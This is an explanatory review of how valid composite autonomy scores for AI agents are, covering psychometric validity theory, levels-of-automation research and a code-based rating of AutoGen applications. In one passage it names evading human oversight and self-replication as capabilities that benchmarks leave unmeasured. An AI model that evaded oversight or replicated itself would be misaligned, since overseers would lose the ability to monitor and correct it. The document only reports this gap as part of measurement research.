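# Construct validity of composite autonomy scores for AI agents

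## What it means for an autonomy score to be valid

An AI agent is a program in which a language model works toward a goal by choosing its own next steps and carrying them out with tools. It may search files, run code, send messages or fill in forms, and it continues until it finishes, gives up or needs a person to respond. An autonomy score is a number or grade for how autonomously such an agent works. Some scores are levels on a scale that runs from a person doing everything to software acting alone. Others are averages of ratings, percentages or lengths of time. Many are composite scores, which combine several indicators into one number under a stated rule. An indicator is any observable quantity or rating that enters a score, such as how often a user approved a step or how many tools the agent can access.

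People want a single autonomy score because it would simplify decisions. A company with forty agents has to decide which to examine first, a buyer wants to compare two products without reading two manuals, and a regulator who wants stricter duties for more autonomous systems needs a threshold. Caban (2026) observes in *Measurement Without Validity* that people already use benchmark scores for agents to support deployment decisions, safety certifications and claims of regulatory compliance. A score used to decide which agents get a human reviewer should measure autonomy, but people use that word for several different things.

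### Four properties that share a name

In a hypothetical example, a company has given one agent, the production agent, the credentials to its live systems. It could delete the customer database, but it stops before every step for an engineer to approve or refuse. A second agent, the overnight agent, runs in a sealed test environment, which is a copy of the software with no network connection and no real data. An engineer starts it in the evening, and fourteen hours later it is still working and nobody has looked at it.

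Two people can disagree about which agent is more autonomous without either being wrong. A security officer worried about what one wrong command could destroy will probably pick the production agent, while a manager who wants to know how much of her engineers' time an agent takes up will pick the overnight agent.

This section distinguishes four properties. *Authority* is what an agent's permissions, tools and access let it do. *Independence* is how far an agent actually works without human direction, approval or intervention. *Capability* is what an agent can complete successfully without human involvement. *Initiative* is starting activity that no instruction, schedule or outside event triggered.

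| Property | Production agent | Overnight agent |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | High | Low |
| Independence | Low | High |
| Capability | Unknown | Unknown |
| Initiative | None seen | None seen |

The capability row requires guessing. The overnight agent ran for fourteen hours without a person, but it may have spent most of that time retrying one failing test. The production agent may be able to do its whole job without help, but we can't tell because the approval rule means it never works alone. An engineer started the overnight agent, and starting it with a timer or an incoming alert instead would not show initiative either. It would show initiative if it finished its assignment and then started a project that nobody had asked for and no event had prompted.

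Researchers on software agents drew related distinctions well before language models. Jeffrey Bradshaw and colleagues, writing in 2004 about adjustable autonomy (systems whose freedom of action people can widen or narrow), separated self-sufficiency from self-directedness. Self-sufficiency is an agent's ability to manage a task by itself, which is close to capability. Self-directedness is freedom from outside control. It covers both authority and independence, because people can control an agent by limiting what it may access or by checking each step. Cristiano Castelfranchi, a cognitive scientist, treated autonomy as a relation in which an agent is autonomous *from* someone and *for* something. On that account, the question "how autonomous is this agent?" is incomplete without adding from whom and for what. The overnight agent is autonomous from its engineer for running tests, but it has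 no autonomy from the administrator who cut its network connection. An office agent might read every mailbox freely and still need a signature to delete one message, and a single score for the whole agent obscures that difference.

### What validity is a property of

Psychologists faced this problem long ago with anxiety, intelligence and dominance. They call a property that a score should measure but nobody can observe directly a construct. The term construct validity came from an American Psychological Association committee that met from 1950 to 1954 to decide what test makers should investigate before publishing a test. Cronbach and Meehl (1955) developed the idea in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*. They argued that construct validation is necessary when no accepted standard is good enough to define the quality being measured. A test is easy to judge when such a standard exists.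 For example, an employer who uses a block-stacking test to predict factory output can compare the scores with the output.

In their example, an experimenter can define hunger as the hours since an animal last ate, but a theorist who takes hunger to mean a need of the body's tissues will reject that definition because it ignores, among other things, how much energy the animal has spent. Hours since the last human message are a similarly incomplete measure of an agent's independence, because the agent may have been working all that time or waiting for a reply.

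Cronbach and Meehl argue that no single measurement fixes the meaning of a construct. Its meaning comes from a "nomological network" of laws that tie it to other constructs and, at some points, to things people can observe. A rough network for independence might hold that it rises when a company removes approval prompts, rises as users come to trust an agent, and falls when the stakes of a task go up. Each link is a prediction that could fail, and a claim to validity has to rest on predictions of this kind. Cronbach and Meehl are blunt that a chain of rationalizations is no substitute.

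They also noted that people can disagree about what a test measures because they define the same word differently. Suppose one psychologist defines aggressiveness as open assault on others, while a colleague also includes repressed hostility. Evidence that convinces the colleague that a test measures aggressiveness will convince the first psychologist that it does not. The security officer and the manager are in the same position, and more data will not settle their disagreement until the maker of the score states which property it is meant to measure.

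Validity belongs to the inferences drawn from a test, not to the test itself. In Cronbach and Meehl's words, one validates "only a principle for making inferences". Forty years later Messick, in *Validity of Psychological Assessment*, built this into a general theory. He defines validity as an overall judgment of how well evidence and theory support the interpretations of a score and the actions based on it. Validity comes in degrees and can change as evidence arrives. Messick uses "score" broadly, for any summary of consistent behaviour, including that of objects and institutions, so the theory can be applied to software without stretching it.

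Validity has to be judged for each interpretation of an autonomy score, not for the number alone. Suppose a log shows 0.2 human interventions per hour. This is fairly good evidence that people seldom intervened in that deployment. Concluding that the agent needs little supervision requires further evidence, including that somebody was watching and would have stepped in if needed. Concluding that the agent is dangerous requires facts about its authority that the log does not contain.

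Messick adds that the name of a construct carries a value judgment. The word "autonomy" implies a merit in a sales brochure and a hazard in a safety review, so a company may want a high score for customers and a low one for safety reviewers.

Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004) propose a much simpler definition in *The Concept of Validity*. They consider a test valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the test's results. In *Validity and Truth*, Borsboom, van Heerden and Mellenbergh treat validity as a matter of fact, so that a test is valid for an attribute if and only if its scores actually measure that attribute. In their view, evidence and argument help people find out whether a test is valid but are not part of validity itself. This position still has followers, including Higgins, Kaplan and colleagues, who propose a similar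 causal concept in *Rethinking psychological measurement* and contrast it with current guidelines, which tie validity to the acceptability of interpretations.

The causal view has the advantage of distinguishing measurement from correlation. Newer agents may get both longer unattended runs and wider permissions simply because they are newer, and a score for permissions would then correlate with independence without measuring it. The drawback is that nobody can check whether a score meets the causal condition until they know whether the attribute exists, which is usually still an open question for a young construct.

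The two views differ on what an overall autonomy score needs in order to be valid. Authority exists, since somebody set the permissions and anyone with access can look them up. Independence also exists, as a fact about what people did while the agent worked. It is harder to show that a further property, autonomy in general, causes both. In the two-agent example, an administrator decided the permissions and an engineer decided to go home, and it is hard to find a single property of either agent that explains both facts. If there is no such property, Borsboom and colleagues would have to deny that an overall autonomy score measures anything, though its parts may. Under Messick's theory, the overall score could still be valid, provided that its maker states a definite interpretation and tests it.

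The most useful definition of construct validity for agents follows Messick. It is the degree to which evidence and theory support interpreting a score as a measure of the intended construct. The causal view is still a useful check because it suggests an experiment in which we change the property, hold everything else constant, and see whether the score changes.

### Reliability and the kinds of evidence

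Reliability comes before validity and is easier to get. *A critical review of scoring options for clinical measurement tools* gives the classical model in one line:

O = T + E

Here O is the observed score, T the true underlying score and E random error. Reliability is the share of the variance in O that comes from T. If the overnight agent runs the same job on ten nights and its score swings between 2 and 9, most of that variation is noise. A steady score can still be wrong. An error that repeats every night, such as one caused by a log that never records interruptions by chat, does not average out and does not change reliability.

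When people or models assign the ratings, reliability includes inter-rater agreement, which is how far separate raters give the same rating. Raw percentages flatter it. Suppose two raters read 100 records of agents at work and mark each one "worked alone" or "had help". Each of them marks 90 as "worked alone", and they agree on 90 records. By chance alone they would agree on about 82, since 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. The usual statistic, kappa, subtracts that:

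κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) ≈ 0.44

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means the agreement expected by chance, so the 90% agreement here corresponds to a rather modest kappa. Caban reviewed 55 papers on agent evaluation and found that 26 reported no statistic of this kind. He chose the papers to cover known failings, so the proportion does not generalize to the whole field. For scores used to decide whether a company may deploy an agent, he proposes a minimum of 0.80 for Krippendorff's alpha, a similar statistic that works for any number of raters.

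Raters can agree perfectly about something false if they share a bias or if the record they read leaves out the same events for all of them. This limit applies directly to model-judged scores, which a language model assigns after reading a record of the agent's work. Caban makes the same point about simulated users, noting that raters who agree on a distorted conversation have shown only that they all saw the same distortion.

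Evidence for validity proper comes in several kinds.

- Content evidence concerns whether the indicators cover the construct. A score for independence that counts approval requests but ignores users who interrupt halfway through a run covers only part of it.
- Convergent evidence is agreement between different measures of the same construct. The share of steps that an agent takes without approval, read from logs, should go up as the minutes that users report spending on supervision go down.
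- Discriminant evidence is proof that a measure can be told apart from measures of other constructs. If an independence score ranks twenty agents in the same order as a coding test does, it may be a capability score under another name.
- Outcome evidence is a demonstrated relation between a score and later behaviour or results that are not part of the score. Agents with high authority scores in March should, for instance, account for more of the costly accidents by September.

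Messick regards convergent and discriminant evidence as basic to construct validation (a multitrait-multimethod matrix presents the two together). Cronbach and Meehl show how to quantify discriminant evidence. If creativity is defined as independent of knowledge, and a creativity test correlates 0.40 with a test of arithmetic knowledge, then at least 16% (0.40²) of the creativity test's reliable variance is unrelated to creativity as defined. If the same test correlates 0.60 with a laboratory task that requires some creativity, 36% is a tentative lower bound on the share of reliable variance that reflects creativity. That share would then be anywhere from 36% to 84%.

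The 16% is irrelevant only because the definition separates creativity from knowledge completely, and the same calculation for independence and capability would depend on the same condition. Independence and capability are different properties, but they may well be correlated, since people tend to leave a competent agent alone. A sensible theory therefore predicts some correlation between them. A correlation near 1 would be worrying, and perhaps one near 0 would be too.

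Outcome evidence is slow to collect. The psychologist Edward Strong had to wait 19 years to find that students with high engineering scores on his interest test were mostly working in engineering. Even then, as Cronbach and Meehl remark, the finding only partly validated the engineering score and lent only a little support to the scores for art or management. Likewise, if the authority component of a composite score for agents predicts accidents, that does not validate the initiative component.

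### Reflective and formative scores

Test makers often cite correlations among their indicators as support for the score. Whether these correlations support it depends on whether the indicators are effects of autonomy or components of it.

In a reflective score the construct causes the indicators. For each indicator the model is

yᵢ = λᵢη + εᵢ

where η is the construct, λᵢ is how strongly it shows in indicator i, and εᵢ is error. Because one cause lies behind all the indicators, they have to move together. With standardized variables and unrelated errors, two indicators that each have λ = 0.8 will correlate at 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. A reflective score whose indicators did not correlate would be in trouble.

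In a formative score, the indicators together define the construct, so the arrows run from the indicators to the construct. Bollen and Bauldry, in *Three Cs in Measurement Models*, use stressful life events as the standard example. Divorce, a new job and a house move add to a person's exposure to stress but are not caused by it, and they need not occur together. Bollen and Bauldry write that awareness of this alternative to reflective measurement spread quickly after Bollen's 1991 work with Richard Lennox. *The COSMIN checklist for evaluating the methodological quality of studies on measurement*, a guide for health researchers, reports agreement among experts that internal consistency (how closely a test's items are related) is meaningful only for reflective items that all measure one construct.

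Bollen and Bauldry split the formative side further, and the split is useful. Sometimes the indicators cause a real further variable, which other things also influence, so the equation needs a term for the causes that nobody listed. In other cases the total is just a sum:

C = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …

A composite of this sort has no error term and no hidden variable behind it. Its weights are choices, so the composite is a matter of convenience. The dispute over validity also applies here, because Borsboom and colleagues require a property that causes the scores, and a sum does not cause its own parts. In *In Defense of Causal-Formative Indicators*, Bollen and Diamantopoulos (2017) acknowledge that indicators that influence their construct are controversial and have met a backlash, and they call their own defence a minority report.

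The authority part of an autonomy score looks formative. The power to read mail, to spend money and to delete records add up to an agent's authority, and an administrator can grant any one without the others. Independence is more plausibly reflective, because if users really have handed the work over, approvals, corrections and interruptions should all become rarer together. An overall score that mixes authority, independence, capability and initiative is almost necessarily formative, since the two agents above show how freely these parts can vary.

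Correlated indicators therefore support only a reflective reading, and only weakly. Kruasom (2026), in *Reflective, formative, hybrid, and composite measurement models in social science research*, points out that indicators can correlate because they share a method or wording. A language model that rates one record on six aspects of autonomy may base all six ratings on a single overall impression, and the ratings would then correlate strongly. Cronbach and Meehl (1955) warned that high internal consistency can lower validity when the theory of the construct does not call for it.

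The validity of a formative score depends on the choice of indicators and the rule that combines them. Suppose the production agent scores 0.9 for authority and 0.1 for independence, and the overnight agent scores the reverse. With equal weights, both get the same composite score of 0.5. With a weight of 0.8 on authority and 0.2 on independence, the production agent leads by 0.74 to 0.26. Swapping the weights reverses the order, even though neither agent has changed.

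The tie at 0.5 results from compensation, meaning that a high value on one indicator makes up for a low value on another when the two are averaged (other rules, such as the geometric mean, allow less of it). Messick discusses an algebra placement test in which a total score lets a student's strong skills offset weak ones, and he asks whether requiring a minimum score on each skill might place students better. He thinks the scoring rule should match what is known about how the parts combine in reality. Adding the indicators seems wrong for scoring the harm an agent could do. Wide authority is dangerous mainly when nobody checks how the agent uses it, so authority and lack of oversight combine more like a product than a sum.

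### Two ways for a score to go wrong

Messick names two main threats to construct validity, and he thinks both occur in every assessment. Construct underrepresentation means the score leaves out an important part of the construct. Construct-irrelevant variance means the score also varies with something outside the construct.

Caban reports a large omission in a set of 194,955 benchmark questions, which researchers sorted by the capabilities that matter under the European Union's AI Act. Of the relevant coverage, 61.6% went to the tendency to make things up and 31.2% to reliable performance. No questions covered evading human oversight, self-replication or autonomous AI development. Averaging all those benchmarks into a measure of regulatory risk would produce a very precise number that left out the most alarming capabilities. A score of unattended hours has the same defect on a small scale,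 because it gives the overnight agent a high mark and doesn't count the production agent's credentials.

Contamination can raise or lower a score. Messick speaks of irrelevant easiness when some accident of the test lets a subject succeed without the quality being measured. Caban reports that agents that did nothing passed 38% of the tasks in one airline-booking benchmark. Irrelevant difficulty is the opposite, as when pupils who know the history fail a history test because they read poorly. An agent may likewise fail because a simulated customer behaves oddly, and Caban cites an experiment in which success rates differed by up to 9 percentage points depending on which language model played the customer. Autonomy scores also have their own contaminants. A slow server lengthens an unattended run. A user who clicks "approve" forty times without reading produces forty recorded approvals, which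 make the agent look far more closely supervised than it was.

What counts as contamination depends on the construct, and Messick admits that the question is contentious. Skill in explaining mathematics contaminates a test of mathematical knowledge but belongs in a test of what American teachers call mathematical power. Capability likewise contaminates a score for independence, because an agent can work alone for hours and achieve nothing. But a score for what an agent could finish without people should measure capability.

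## Levels of automation tested against human performance

Engineers graded machines by how much they left to people long before AI agents existed. Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank published the best-known scale in 1978, in a report on remotely controlled undersea vehicles. Psychologists later tested experimentally whether a machine's grade predicts how well its human operators perform. Few other autonomy scores have been tested against outcomes.

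### Ten levels and four stages

In its usual wording, the scale runs as follows.

1. The computer gives no help, and the person makes every decision.
2. The computer lists all the options.
3. It narrows them to a few.
4. It suggests one.
5. It carries out its suggestion if the person approves.
6. It gives the person a limited time to veto, then acts.
7. It acts, then always informs the person.
8. It acts, and informs the person only if asked.
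9. It acts, and informs the person only if it chooses to.
10. It decides everything and ignores the person.

The steps measure different things. Levels 2 to 4 concern how far the computer narrows a choice, levels 5 and 6 concern consent, and levels 7 to 9 concern what the computer tells the person afterwards. Going from 6 to 7 removes the person's chance to stop an action, while going from 8 to 9 changes only the reporting. The numbers therefore give the order of the levels, but the distances between them are not necessarily equal.

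The production agent in the earlier example, which waits for an engineer's approval, works at level 5. The overnight agent works at about level 8, although it has no real data to damage. The scale mostly describes how much independence a designer planned for a system. It does not measure capability, so a level 10 system may be very bad at its job.

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) wanted an objective basis for deciding which functions to automate and how far. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* divides a task into four stages, each with its own level of automation: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. In a hospital, one system might flag abnormal symptoms, combine them into a diagnosis, recommend a treatment and run the infusion pump. Another might make the diagnosis but leave the treatment entirely to a doctor.

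Researchers who wanted a single variable merged the four levels, one for each stage, into a "degree of automation". A system has a higher degree of automation if it has a higher level within a stage, automates a later stage, or combines higher levels with more stages.

The three rules can't rank two systems when one is higher at an early stage and the other at a later one. Suppose each stage gets 0 for manual, 1 for low and 2 for high. System A scores 2, 2, 0, 0, so it diagnoses well but gives no advice on treatment. System B scores 2, 1, 1, 0, so its diagnosis is weaker but it gives some advice on treatment. Both add up to 4. Doubling the weight of the third stage puts B ahead by 5 to 4, and doubling the second instead puts A ahead by 6 to 5. Ranking A and B therefore requires choosing weights.

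### Three axes for unmanned systems

The *Autonomy Levels for Unmanned Systems (ALFUS) Framework* (2007), sponsored by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), addresses the related problem of how to compare machines that do different jobs in different places. It covers uncrewed aircraft, ground vehicles and vessels. Its three axes are mission complexity, environmental complexity and human independence, each with its own metrics.

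Human independence needs its own axis because even a trivial device can run without people. A thermostat may go untouched for years, so on a scale of independence alone it would outrank a rescue robot that works inside a collapsed building and has its operator take over twice an hour. The other two axes measure how much harder the robot's task and environment are.

Scoring autonomy on separate axes helps only if the scores aren't combined. Suppose the thermostat gets 10 for independence and 0 on the other axes, and the robot gets 4, 4 and 2. An equally weighted average gives both 3.3, because the thermostat's independence makes up for having almost nothing to do. RoboticLab's online teaching text *Autonomy levels* describes ALFUS as a model for combining the results of several tests into a level, and stresses that ALFUS is not itself a test.

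The working group knew about much of this. Its 2007 document lists measurement scales, weights and overlap among the axes as issues, and treats the system's performance as a "hidden" fourth axis. The group also renamed its central concept from "levels of autonomy" to "Contextual Autonomous Capability", which shifts the construct from working without people to managing a given job in a given setting.

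NIST reached these definitions by consensus over 17 workshops, starting in 2003. Agreement among practitioners from more than 20 government organizations is reasonable evidence of content validity, since they know what their machines have to do. But it cannot show that a robot with a higher rating will later need fewer rescues or cause fewer accidents.

### What 18 pooled experiments found

Degree of automation has a better record of predicting human performance. In 2014 Linda Onnasch, Christopher Wickens, Huiyang Li and Dietrich Manzey pooled 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation. They were testing a trade-off they called the lumberjack effect, after the saying that taller trees fall harder. Under this hypothesis, more automation improves performance and reduces workload while everything works. It also reduces people's situation awareness (their grasp of what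 the system is doing and what will happen next), which makes them worse at taking over when the automation fails.

Onnasch ranked the conditions in each experiment by degree of automation, with manual work at 0, and two of her co-authors checked the ranks. None of the 18 experiments contained a conflict like the one between systems A and B. Onnasch and her co-authors say they could not have resolved such a conflict.

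They also ranked the outcomes, giving conditions tied ranks unless they differed significantly. For each experiment they then computed Kendall's tau, a correlation between two rank orders that runs from −1 to +1. If only the highest of three degrees of automation did significantly better than the other two, tau is 0.82, regardless of the size of the advantage. They chose this method because few of the original papers reported effect sizes.

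| Outcome | Experiments | Average tau with degree of automation |
|---|---|---|
| Main task, automation working | 16 | +0.51 |
| Main task, after automation fails | 9 | −0.34 |
| Subjective workload | 12 | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |

The first result is solid, since 12 of the 16 experiments pointed the same way and only one the other way. The second is statistically significant but comes from nine experiments, five of which showed a decline. The workload result is weaker than it looks. Six experiments found that workload fell, two found that it rose sharply and four found no relation. The reported p-value is 0.056, but the t value of −1.28 falls short even of the critical value listed beside it, −1.36.

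The result for situation awareness is only just significant, and the way it was measured is also a problem. In some experiments, people answered direct questions about the state of the system. In others, a loss of awareness was inferred from mistakes, such as following wrong advice from the automation. Those mistakes are also a form of poor failure handling, so a link between low awareness and poor handling of failures is partly built into the measure.

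A later analysis looked at six experiments that crossed the boundary from automation that analyses information to automation that helps choose an action. In those six, the correlation with routine performance rose to +0.68, and the correlation with performance after a failure fell to −0.90. This suggests that people recover badly when they have stopped making the choices themselves. But the −0.90 comes from just two experiments, because the other four did not measure recovery from failure, so the hypothesis needs more testing before it can support a design rule.

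These experiments are imperfect, but they offer a kind of evidence that correlations among indicators cannot provide. The experimenters set the degree of automation themselves, so differences in performance between conditions can be attributed to the automation, and performance is not part of the score. The experiments suggest that degree of automation predicts human performance, at least in laboratories.

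### The dispute over nuclear plant operators

Most participants in those laboratory studies were students. *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2020) tested the same predictions on licensed crews in a full-scope simulator of a nuclear power plant. The crews worked through realistic procedures with a computerized procedure system, in a manual condition and at three higher degrees of automation. Situation awareness rose with automation, whereas the lumberjack effect implies that it should fall. The expected effects on workload and on performance after a failure did not appear.

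In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, Jamieson and Skraaning examined the four pooled experiments whose participants were not students. The taus for routine performance were −0.82, 0, 0 and +1, which show no pattern. Three of the four experiments measured situation awareness, and none found a relation. Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that there is little evidence for predicting the effects of automation in complex work.

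"Little evidence" is right, but the same table shows that hardly anyone had tested whether the effect occurs in experts. Only one of the four experiments, a study of air traffic controllers, measured how people coped after the automation failed. It found zero correlation on every outcome, but one null result is not enough to show that experts are immune to the effect.

In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues raised five objections to the nuclear study. The main one is that the simulated failure was in the plant, where a valve did not close, while the procedure system kept working. The lumberjack effect is about failures of the automation itself, such as an aid that suggests a wrong step or suddenly stops working. An aid that works may well help a crew deal with a stuck valve, and a more automated aid may help more.

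They also objected to the measure of situation awareness, which asked operators how important various plant parameters were. An operator can know that the state of a valve matters without knowing whether the valve is open. The study may also have been too small to detect a real difference, with eight crews in each counterbalanced condition. It did not measure routine performance, so it could not compare routine work with failure. The operators' own ratings of how far they had fallen out of the loop supported the lumberjack effect, and Wickens and colleagues thought the study gave these ratings too little weight.

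The objection about ratings has some force. Jamieson and Skraaning's *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling* (2018), a set of slides from before publication, gives statistics for what appears to be the same experiment. The rise in situation awareness had F = 2.68 and p = 0.05, while the out-of-the-loop ratings had F = 5.12 and a p-value that rounds to zero. On those figures, the evidence was stronger for the out-of-the-loop result, which fitted the lumberjack effect. The slides also classify the crews' task performance as routine performance, whereas the published study treats it as performance under failure. If the same two researchers, reanalysing an experiment that others had led, could classify it either way, the dispute over what had failed is substantive.

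In defence of the awareness measure, the slides report that it had responded to differences between scenarios and had worked well in another experiment at the same laboratory. In *The Harder They Fall?* (2020), Jamieson and Skraaning answered each of the five criticisms and kept their sceptical conclusion, but their opponents regard the question as open.

Both papers' findings are narrower than their titles. The pooled experiments show a trade-off for mostly inexperienced people on tasks they had recently learned. The nuclear study shows that trained crews with a working aid did not perform measurably worse with more automation when the plant developed a fault. Neither paper establishes how a trained crew copes when a highly automated aid fails, which is the case that matters most for safety.

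Research on driving suggests that results vary so much partly because people use the attention that automation frees in different ways. *Effects of adaptive cruise control and highly automated driving* (2014), a review of experiments, found that drivers who took up other tasks had worse situation awareness with automation than without it. Some drivers look away from the road when a highly automated car lets them. Vasta and Biondi (2025), in *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*, still described earlier findings on workload and on glances away from the road as mixed. A level fixed at the design stage doesn't record what people do with the attention they save, which is a fact about independence in use.

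### Whether work has a level at all

These experiments assume that conditions can be ranked by level of automation, which is easy when a researcher builds four versions of one aid. Jamieson and Skraaning tried to do this for realistic work, using six scenarios from a 1998 simulator study that two process experts and a nuclear engineer had classified by level of automation. The simulator had logged which automatic devices were active and for how long, along with the operators' manual replacements. Jamieson and Skraaning built several indices from these logs. One subtracted manual actions from automatic ones, another compared durations, and others combined the two or left manual work out.

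The indices disagreed with one another, and none matched the experts. Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that almost any classification of a scenario was possible, depending on the formula. Each formula was sensible and used objective data, yet the choice of formula decided the ranking. This is a serious concern for anyone who plans to compute an autonomy score from logs. However, this was a single study with six scenarios, and the experts may have been wrong too.

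The Defense Science Board's *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012) had criticized levels of autonomy more generally. The task force behind it, which advised the US Secretary of Defense, reviewed many studies of levels that the department had paid for. Its co-chairs called levels "not particularly helpful" for design, and even counterproductive. They argued that levels draw attention to the computer when designers should be thinking about how computer and operator work together. They also argued that levels wrongly imply that machine intelligence comes in discrete steps and that a vehicle can stay at one level for a whole mission.

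A drone may take off, follow waypoints and land automatically, while a person makes every decision about what to photograph in between. A single autonomy level for the drone has to ignore one part of the flight or blend the two. The Defense Science Board's definition, quoted in Bornstein's (2015) *DoD Autonomy Roadmap*, accordingly describes autonomy as a capability that makes "a particular action" of a system automatic or, within set limits, self-governing. The Board wanted designers to state who does which thinking, at which level of command and in which phase of the mission, and to make the trade-offs visible.

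Jamieson and Skraaning cite a report for the Federal Aviation Administration on airlines that had adopted strict levels of automation for their pilots. Several dropped the levels after some experience, because pilots switch the autopilot, flight director and automatic throttle on and off independently, and the combinations cannot be ranked in a single order from least to most automated. At a 2014 workshop on oil drilling, a speaker asked whether anyone present found levels of automation useful, and nobody said yes.

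David Kaber, an engineer who helped develop levels of automation and still defends them, accepts that results from individual experiments conflict. According to Jamieson and Skraaning, he keeps the approach because it is convenient and because researchers have nothing better to offer designers. He wants more detailed models, and he cites the car industry, where the engineering society SAE adopted a six-level standard for driving automation. Wickens (2017), in *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After*, argues that both simpler and more elaborate versions of the trade-off model can address some of Kaber's concerns about using it in design.

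The lack of an alternative is a weak argument for a scale, since a misleading scale can be worse than none. The car standard is a stronger example because engineers use it. Its widespread use shows that people find the levels convenient for communication, but not that the levels predict crashes. Jamieson and Skraaning add that the standard keeps its levels in a neat order by excluding systems such as automatic emergency braking, even though these systems intervene in driving.

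The Board's memorandum bases its argument on a review of studies and reports no test of levels against outcomes, so a rough ordering of levels may still predict something useful. A scale that is a poor guide for designing a drone may be good enough to identify which of two versions of a warning system requires more operator training. In Messick's view of validity, each of these uses needs its own supporting evidence.

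### How far an ordinal score can go

The evidence on degree of automation supports comparisons between versions of the same aid on the same task, but not comparisons across tasks. The 18 experiments don't show whether an email program at level 7 is riskier than a plant controller at level 5, and a company that ranks forty different agents on one scale is making that kind of comparison. The experiments also don't support arithmetic on levels. An agent that works at level 1 for half its tasks and level 9 for the other half averages 5, the level at which a person approves every suggestion, but it doesn't work that way on any of its tasks.

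These results also do not show how many levels are worth having. If most of the harm to recovery comes when automation goes from analysing information to choosing actions, then asking only whether a system chooses actions might predict recovery nearly as well as ten levels. A fair test would check whether finer levels improve the prediction once that distinction is taken into account. Only two of the pooled experiments both covered the distinction and measured recovery, which is far too few for this test.

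A higher degree of automation predicted better performance under routine conditions and worse performance when something went wrong. An autonomy score that "predicts performance" could therefore predict either improvement or decline, and anyone who claims outcome evidence for it has to specify which kind of performance, whose, and under what conditions.

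## Scores read from code and documentation

The researchers who studied degrees of automation knew how the aids in their experiments worked, but a company that buys an AI agent has to find out how it works. It can run the agent and watch, but this takes time, and an agent that can spend money or delete files may do damage during the test. Reading the program code or the public documentation is faster and safer. These sources show how developers set an agent up, but not what the agent and its users did afterward.

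### Five attributes in the code of ten applications

*Measuring AI Agent Autonomy* (Cihon, Stein and colleagues, 2025) rated ten applications without running them. All ten use AutoGen, an open-source framework for building language-model agents that converse with one another and use tools. A rater can look in an application's source code for its AutoGen settings, such as the one that controls whether an agent may run code it has written.

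The study is about "decision autonomy", a system's ability to implement decisions without human oversight. After reviewing laws and standards, including the ALFUS framework for unmanned systems, the researchers split this into impact, meaning the consequences a system could have, and oversight, meaning how far people can monitor and direct it. Of the five attributes, actions and environment belong to impact and the other three to oversight.

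| Attribute | Lower autonomy | Middle | Higher autonomy | What raters looked for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actions | Conversation only | Preset tools | Any code | `code_execution_config` |
| Environment | Limits on internet, memory and computing power | Docker container | Internet and the host machine | `use_docker`, `browser_config` |
| Orchestration | Fixed sequence | Flexible, with a limit | No limit | `max_rounds`, `max_consecutive_auto_reply` |
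| Human-in-the-loop | Always consults the user | Consults on when to stop | Never consults | `human_input_mode` |
| Observability | Dashboard or explanations for users | Logs | No logs | Logging, display and reply functions |

A Docker container is an isolated software environment that keeps an agent from altering the machine it runs on. Orchestration is how the agents in a system pass work among themselves, and the limit caps how many rounds or replies they may go through.

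Most ratings rest on one or two lines of code. An application gets the lower level for actions if its developer set `code_execution_config` to False, and the middle level if its instructions also tell an agent to "execute the function". If the code doesn't set it to False, the application gets the higher level. For orchestration, an application gets the middle level if its code sets a limit above one, and the higher level if its code sets no limit. Both rules treat a missing line as high autonomy, which is right only if the framework is permissive by default.

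Under the environment rule, an application that runs in Docker gets the lower level if it has no web browser configured. That level is supposed to mean limits such as restricted internet access, but AutoGen's containers can reach the internet by default.

Eight of the ten applications could run arbitrary code, seven had access to both the internet and the host machine, and seven never consulted the user. All ten had at least some logs. The study's text says that no system got a "lower" rating for observability, but five have that rating in the results table. The sentence was probably meant to say "higher", since the explanation given is that open-source developers value transparency.

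Most of the applications kept AutoGen's default settings for human oversight, so these ratings partly describe choices that AutoGen's developers made. Composio was an exception on a different setting, consistently overriding the default to run code outside Docker. Composio and AutoGen Studio are also platforms on which users build agents with varying degrees of autonomy, so a single rating for either platform can't apply to every agent built on it.

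### Agreement among three raters

Three researchers scored the applications and then settled on consensus ratings. Their overall agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa (which handles more than two raters), was 0.64, which Cihon and colleagues call substantial. Agreement was 0.67 for orchestration, 0.65 for human-in-the-loop, 0.60 for environment, 0.47 for observability and 0.30 for actions. All of these are below the minimum of 0.80 that Caban proposes, although he sets it for a slightly different statistic.

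The kappa for actions was only 0.30, although whether an agent can run code seems easy to look up. Cihon and colleagues explain that AutoGen's own setting doesn't settle the matter because developers may add custom tools or a second framework. The ratings were also very uneven, with eight applications at the higher level and two at the middle. If individual raters used the levels in the same proportions as the consensus, they would agree by chance 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²), and a kappa of 0.30 would correspond to about 78% raw agreement. The same estimate for orchestration gives 80%. On this rough calculation, the raters agreed about equally often on actions and orchestration, and least often on observability, at about 74%.

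That doesn't rescue the actions rating, because high raw agreement means little when nearly every application gets the same level.

The overall kappa of 0.64, by contrast, probably overstates how well raters agree about differences between applications, which is the agreement needed to rank them. The average kappa for the five attributes is only 0.54. An overall kappa can exceed that average if it pools all the ratings, because it then also counts raters' agreement that these applications usually run code and usually keep some record.

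Consensus did not remove every inconsistency. The study says that in both Dream Team and GraphRAG, one sub-agent involves a person, while the sub-agents that do the work run without human involvement. The published rules give a mixed arrangement the middle level for human-in-the-loop, but the results table puts Dream Team at the higher level and GraphRAG at the lower.

`human_input_mode` is hard to interpret in a mixed design, where one agent may talk to the user after every step while a dozen others work out of the user's view. Even an agent set to "always" can continue after a delay if its developer has given it an automatic reply. Cihon and colleagues also ask whether an agent that seeks approval only after trying several search tools is more autonomous than one that seeks it after each mouse click. They think the answer might depend on which kinds of action require approval, but the three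 levels don't record this.

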